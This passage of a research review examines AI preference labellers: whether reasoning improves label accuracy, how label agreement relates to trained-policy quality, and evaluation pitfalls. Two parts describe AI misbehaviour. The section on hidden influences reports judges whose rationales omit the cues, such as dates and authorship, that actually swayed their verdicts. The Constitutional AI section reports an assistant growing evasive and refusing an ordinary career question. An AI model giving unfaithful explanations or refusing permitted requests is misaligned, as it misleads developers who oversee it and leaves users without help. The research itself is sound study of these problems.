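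The result may also apply only to short rationales. RewardBench takes most of its Chat Hard pairs from LLMBar, and on that group Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 18.7 points. GPT-4o lost accuracy on the same group when it gave brief explanations. A thinking model can reread the instruction and correct a wrong first judgement, whereas a model writing a two-sentence rationale tends to justify it. The two models also differ in other ways, so confirming this would require comparing short and long reasoning in the same model.

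To test the original idea, researchers need pairs where people reliably agree on the winner but struggle to explain why. They could have several readers choose between short stories, keep the pairs with near-unanimous choices, and ask new readers to predict the winners from the first group's written reasons alone. If the new readers predict badly on a pair, the criterion is hard to express. If the idea is right, reasoning should lower a labeller's agreement with the first group more on those pairs than on pairs where the new readers predict well.

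### Rationales that hide what decided the verdict

A labeller can be swayed by something that never appears in its rationale. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, adding irrelevant statements about where a response came from. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a Reddit question-and-answer dataset, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

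The prompt stated either that the first response dated from 2025 and the second from 1950, or the reverse. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. For Gemini the shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

Statements about authorship also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source, compared with 44% when the descriptions were swapped. For the stories, swapping the "human" and "language model" descriptions lowered the rate at which Gemini chose the first story from 83% to 61%. These descriptions never appeared as a reason in either judge's explanations, which referred to clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

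With 100 pairs per condition, the shifts of 3 to 7 points could be noise, but those of 16 points or more are hard to dismiss. The dates can matter for factual questions, since an answer from 1950 might be out of date, and it would be reasonable for a judge's explanation to say so. But a developer reading the explanations would never discover that the date had any influence.

A more serious limitation for preference labelling is that the prompt asked the judges to choose a response first and give a reason second. The experiment therefore tests justifications written after the verdict, and reasoning that comes before it might behave differently. This limitation matters less when applying the results to PaLM 2's zero-shot rationales, which also began with the verdict in the printed examples.

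*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives some evidence about reasoning that precedes the answer. It tested Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode on 100 everyday moral dilemmas from Scruples and measured how much each reasoning step affected the outcome. When the prompt hinted at the answer, most steps had no substantial effect, and the hint had often settled the result before the model began reasoning. The model was very small and judged single dilemmas, so the finding may not carry over to a large labeller that compares responses.

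Neither experiment shows that writing a rationale makes the labels less accurate. The added descriptions would probably sway a direct verdict too, and Marioriyad and colleagues did not include a condition without explanations. Their results do rule out using rationales as the main check for bias. A developer who suspects that labels depend on length, source or date should change that feature and see whether the verdict changes, as Marioriyad and colleagues did.

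### Thinking for too long

Thinking models can reach a good answer and then abandon it, which rarely happens with short rationales. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. In those categories, the model's first answer was sometimes right, and further reasoning could lead it to switch to a wrong one.

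*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar problem in theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a person in a story knows or believes. Longer reasoning was associated with failure. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length caused some of the failures and wasn't only a sign of harder questions. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for reasons to support one. They were less likely to choose wrong options when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the options.

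A preference labeller runs the same risk, because it sees both responses before it starts to reason. It might help to have the labeller work out what a good response needs before it compares the two, much as writing its own answer first seemed to help GPT-4 on LLMBar. But both of these 2026 tests use questions with right answers, and neither measures agreement with human preferences. The drops that Li, Peng and Xu found in 2026 do concern human preferences, but unreadable verdicts may explain much of them.

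### Reasoning that another model wrote

Some studies show a judge the reasoning of the model that produced the answer. They test how reading that reasoning affects the judge's labels, which is a separate question from whether the judge should use chain-of-thought reasoning itself. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and it got only 23.2% right. Judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with or without seeing the reasoning behind it.

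When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, attaching the reasoning to the answers raised its acceptance rate from 57.8% to 88.0% and lowered its accuracy from 58.2% to 33.2%. Stronger judges could often use the reasoning to find mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75.8% to 84.0%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 74.0%.

On easy maths problems, attaching the reasoning also raised the weak judge's accuracy, from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 99% of all answers when it saw the reasoning, so it could score well without checking any of them. With a weak labeller, it is probably safer to remove a response's reasoning before labelling the response.

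## Does higher agreement produce a better trained model?

Higher agreement with human labels probably helps, but it only roughly predicts how good the trained model will be. In the most direct test, people preferred the model whose training labels agreed slightly more often with human raters. However, a labeller with far lower agreement produced a model about as good. Higher agreement is also the wrong goal when the human labels favour behaviour the developer no longer wants.

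### Two prompts, two policies

Lee and colleagues labelled the summary pairs with two prompts, one with the base preamble and no reasoning (76.1% agreement) and one with the detailed preamble and reasoning (78.0%). They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy. Both policies started from the same small PaLM 2 model, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained using the higher-agreement labels 59% of the time, which is significantly different from 50%.

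People often prefer longer summaries, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the result for summaries of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and took its prediction for a ratio of 1. The 59% fell to 55%. They don't report a significance test for the corrected figure or the number of comparisons behind it. With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be 4.4 points, so the range around 55% would only just exclude an even split.

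Reasoning probably also made the second policy's labels more extreme, so the policy might have won because its training signal was stronger rather than because its labels were right more often.

### A less accurate reward model and a better policy

When Lee and colleagues tested the two reward models on held-out human preferences, the order reversed. The model trained on the base labels agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs, while the one trained on the detailed labels with reasoning agreed on 74.2%. The researchers also trained a policy on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, whose agreement was only 62.7%. The next table gives percentages for all three, including how often people preferred each policy to the starting model.

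| Labels | Label agreement | Reward model agreement | Policy's win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, base prompt | 76.1 | 77.9 | 63 | 59 |
| Large model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0 | 74.2 | 67 | 63 |
| Smallest model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7 | 66.4 | 68 | 59 |

The win rates are close, and they vary from one evaluation to another. In the main experiment, which used the same large labeller and detailed prompt, the policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, or 59% after correction. The smallest labeller's label agreement was 15 points lower, but its policy's win rate was only 3 points lower before correction, which was not a significant difference, and was the same after correction.

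Part of the explanation may be that random errors in the labels cancel out. Suppose that a careful labeller would give response A a probability p, and that a careless one reverses the label with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The average label q for pairs of that kind is then

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

As long as e is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the average label is 0.74, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20 but still scores A higher. Much of the smallest model's position bias probably has the same effect, since the order of two responses is unrelated to their quality. A consistent error, such as always favouring the longer summary, does not average out, but the agreement score counts both kinds of error equally.

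Reinforcement learning also depends mostly on which responses the reward model ranks highest, whereas agreement gives every pair the same weight. Suppose people would rank four summaries A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A reward model that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five of the six pairs right, while one that ranks them A, D, C, B gets only three. A policy trained hard against the first learns to write summaries like B, while one trained hard against the second learns to write summaries like A, so the less accurate reward model produces the better policy. The example is extreme, but it shows why Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect its usefulness, and that developers should judge it by the policy it produces.

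### What can a test of two policies show?

If agreement had no influence, the policy trained on the higher-agreement labels would still have an even chance of beating the other. The significance test shows that evaluators preferred one policy to the other, but it doesn't show that the difference in agreement was the reason.

Training also involves chance, because a policy learns from responses it samples. Lee and colleagues also had to choose a final version of each policy. They took four versions with high rewards, asked a language model to compare each version's summaries with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. Two policies trained from the same labels could therefore differ, and we can't tell by how much without repeated runs.

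A larger test would train policies on labels from, say, five prompts, with several runs for each. If agreement didn't matter, the five policies would rank in the same order as their labels' agreement only 1 time in 120. Lee and colleagues say that their comparison is too limited for general conclusions.

They also found that changing how they used the feedback had about as large an effect as the better labelling prompt. Instead of training a reward model, they had the smallest PaLM 2 model score each summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People compared the resulting policy with one trained through a reward model with the same labeller, and preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length.

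### Nine comparisons of two labelling methods

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, training policies from three base models on harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries, with Llama 3.3 70B as the labeller. Two of their set-ups differ only in the labelling method. One uses randomly chosen principles, as in Constitutional AI, and the other uses zero-shot reasoning and shows the labeller each pair in both orders. GPT-4o compared 1,000 of each policy's responses with the base model's. The table gives the policies' win rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, first with principles and then with reasoning and both orders.

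| Base model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 79 → 83 | 85 → 86 | 75 → 80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83 → 88 | 87 → 90 | 79 → 85 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88 → 91 | 89 → 93 | 86 → 90 |

The second method won all nine comparisons, by an average of 3.9 points. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen about one time in 500. This is better evidence that labelling affects the result than a single pair of policies would be.

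The result is weaker evidence about any one change to the prompt, because the second method adds both reasoning and the swapped order, and also drops the principles. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to less noise in the labels, which is plausible. But GPT-4o was the judge, and if its preferences resemble the labeller's, human judges may find a smaller gain.

They also compared two policies trained on the same labelled pairs in a different order, so the labels' agreement with people was identical. Some pairs were easy because the researchers had prompted a model to write one deliberately good and one deliberately bad response. Training the reward model from easy pairs to hard ones, instead of from hard to easy, raised the policies' win rates by 10 to 13 points with the two smaller base models.

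Clean labels were not enough to produce a better model either. One set-up used only pairs with a deliberate contrast, which need no labeller and should contain few errors. Its policies did worse in seven of nine comparisons, and tied in another, against policies trained on ordinary pairs labelled with reasoning in both orders. Lin and colleagues conclude that a reward model also needs difficult pairs, even though their labels are less reliable.

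### Reasoning in Constitutional AI: more harmless, less helpful

Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on harmlessness labels made with reasoning and another on labels made without it. Crowdworkers then talked with two models at once and chose the better reply at each step. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, where the difference between two models' scores predicts how often crowdworkers will prefer one to the other. The assistant trained with reasoning came out slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

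The difference could be due to chance. The crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, spread over 24 versions of the models. Each version took part in about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points.

Even if the difference is real, reasoning may not have caused it. When Bai and colleagues added reasoning, they also switched from a pretrained labeller to one trained with RLHF, rewrote the prompt as a conversation and clamped the probabilities. Any of these changes could have affected the assistant.

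A gain in harmlessness that comes with a loss in helpfulness is not clearly an improvement, because a developer can often get the same result by training for longer or by giving the harmlessness labels more weight. Comparing equally helpful models is more informative. Bai and colleagues found that, at a given level of helpfulness, both assistants trained on AI labels were more harmless than the ones trained on human labels.

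Reasoning had clearly improved the larger labellers' accuracy on the 438 test comparisons, but the assistant changed only slightly, and partly for the worse.

### When the human labels are out of date

The comparison with human labels is complicated because Bai and colleagues changed their definition of a good response between collecting the labels and testing the models. The earlier crowdworkers compared responses only by how harmful they were, which probably favoured replies such as "I can't answer that". For the tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent reply when both were similarly harmless. They also hired the new crowdworkers through a different company.

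The new instructions applied only to the tests, so the crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels by a different standard from the old one it had learned. Its harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. If they are right, fitting the old human labels more closely made the new raters score the model lower. The mismatch also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to human feedback, since human labels collected under the new instructions might have done much better.

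One sample conversation shows how this affects agreement. A user asks what the best career path is for a woman. The assistant trained on human labels replies that it cannot respond. The one trained on AI labels recommends any career that uses her skills and she is passionate about, and suggests looking for flexible work.

Suppose a crowdworker under the old instructions chose the refusal because it can't offend anyone. An AI labeller whose principle is to choose the most thoughtful and respectful answer picks the other reply. The labeller scores 0 for agreement on this pair, although it chose the reply the developer wants. Under the new instructions, the same label would probably score 1.

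Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test pairs offer a similar choice between an evasive reply and an equally harmless one that engages with the question. The old raters chose the evasive reply on 80% of these pairs, and new raters would choose the engaged one on 90%. Without the principle, the labeller chooses the engaged reply on 40% of them, and with it, on 90%. On the other 800 pairs, the principle changes nothing, and the labeller matches each group of raters 72% of the time. If the labeller's choices on the 200 pairs are otherwise unrelated to the raters', overall agreement is as follows.

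| Labeller | Agreement with old labels | Agreement with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without the principle | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| With the principle | 62.8% | 74.0% |

A developer who had only the old labels would see a drop of 6 points and probably discard the principle, even though the score fell because the principle corrected a mistake that those labels still contain.

Agreement and outcome also diverge in the harmlessness results of Lee and colleagues, who used Anthropic's older labels. The table compares their reward models and policies trained on human labels with those trained on AI labels.

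| Task | Reward model agreement, human labels | Reward model agreement, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | preferred to starting model 73% | preferred to starting model 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | preferred to starting model 64% | preferred to starting model 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of responses harmless | 88% of responses harmless |

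Reward models trained on human labels agreed with people more on every task than those trained on AI labels, but the policies trained with them were no better on two tasks and worse on the third. They had an advantage in the agreement test because the test labels came from the same pool of raters as their training labels. A reward model can score higher on such a test by learning those raters' habits, even if other people don't share them.

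The harmlessness result doesn't prove that the AI labels were better, though. Evaluators rated each response on its own as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. The 12-point advantage could partly be evasiveness, which Bai and colleagues wrote their new instructions to discourage.

### Labels with the same average agreement can differ

An overall agreement rate also depends on how hard the test pairs are. Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label OpenAI's summary pairs and found that its accuracy fell as the human raters became less confident. A reward model trained on AI labels was also much less accurate on the harder pairs.

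Two prompts can have the same agreement on a test set but produce training labels of different quality. Suppose one prompt is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and another on 91% and 64%. Both score 77.5% on a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard pairs. If four fifths of the training pairs are hard, which is likely when the two responses in each pair come from the same model, the first prompt scores 67.0% and the second 69.4%.

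Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the rater was confident, but they trained the reward models on the full set, including the close calls. This difference could explain why the order of the two reward models trained on summaries was the reverse of the order by agreement. Reasoning with detailed criteria may have improved the labels on clear pairs and made them worse on close ones. Lee and colleagues could check this by measuring each prompt's agreement separately at different levels of rater confidence.

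The average can also hide a consistent preference. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used 60 pairs of short stories written from the same premises, with one story in each pair from a model trained to reason and the other from a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair. An AI judge rated each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher mean counted as its choice.

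The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, but readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. On the DeepSeek pairs, readers gave the reasoning model's story 42.9% of their votes, yet the judge still chose it 95% of the time. The researchers had picked the judge's models and prompts because their ratings matched human ratings on 97 older stories, with a rank correlation of 0.644. Those stories varied more in quality, so agreement on them was weak evidence that the judge would agree with readers on these closer pairs.

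While choosing the judge's set-up, the researchers tried several models with 5, 7 or 10 demonstrations, with and without chain-of-thought, and kept the best combination for each quality. The best one for narrative complexity used chain-of-thought. All five chosen configurations strongly favoured the reasoning models, so reasoning before the rating did not remove the bias. The main results don't compare otherwise identical judges with and without chain-of-thought, so they can't show whether it made the bias stronger or weaker.

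A policy trained on this judge's labels would learn whatever separates the two kinds of story. Sentence length may be part of it, since stories with shorter sentences scored higher for engagement (the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70). But it can't fully explain the difference, because the two DeepSeek models write sentences of almost the same length.

An agreement score would do little to expose the problem. Two readers chose the same story only 51.9% of the time, so a labeller that always picked the majority's choice would match a new reader on at most about 60% of pairs. A labeller that always picked the reasoning model's story would match about 55%.
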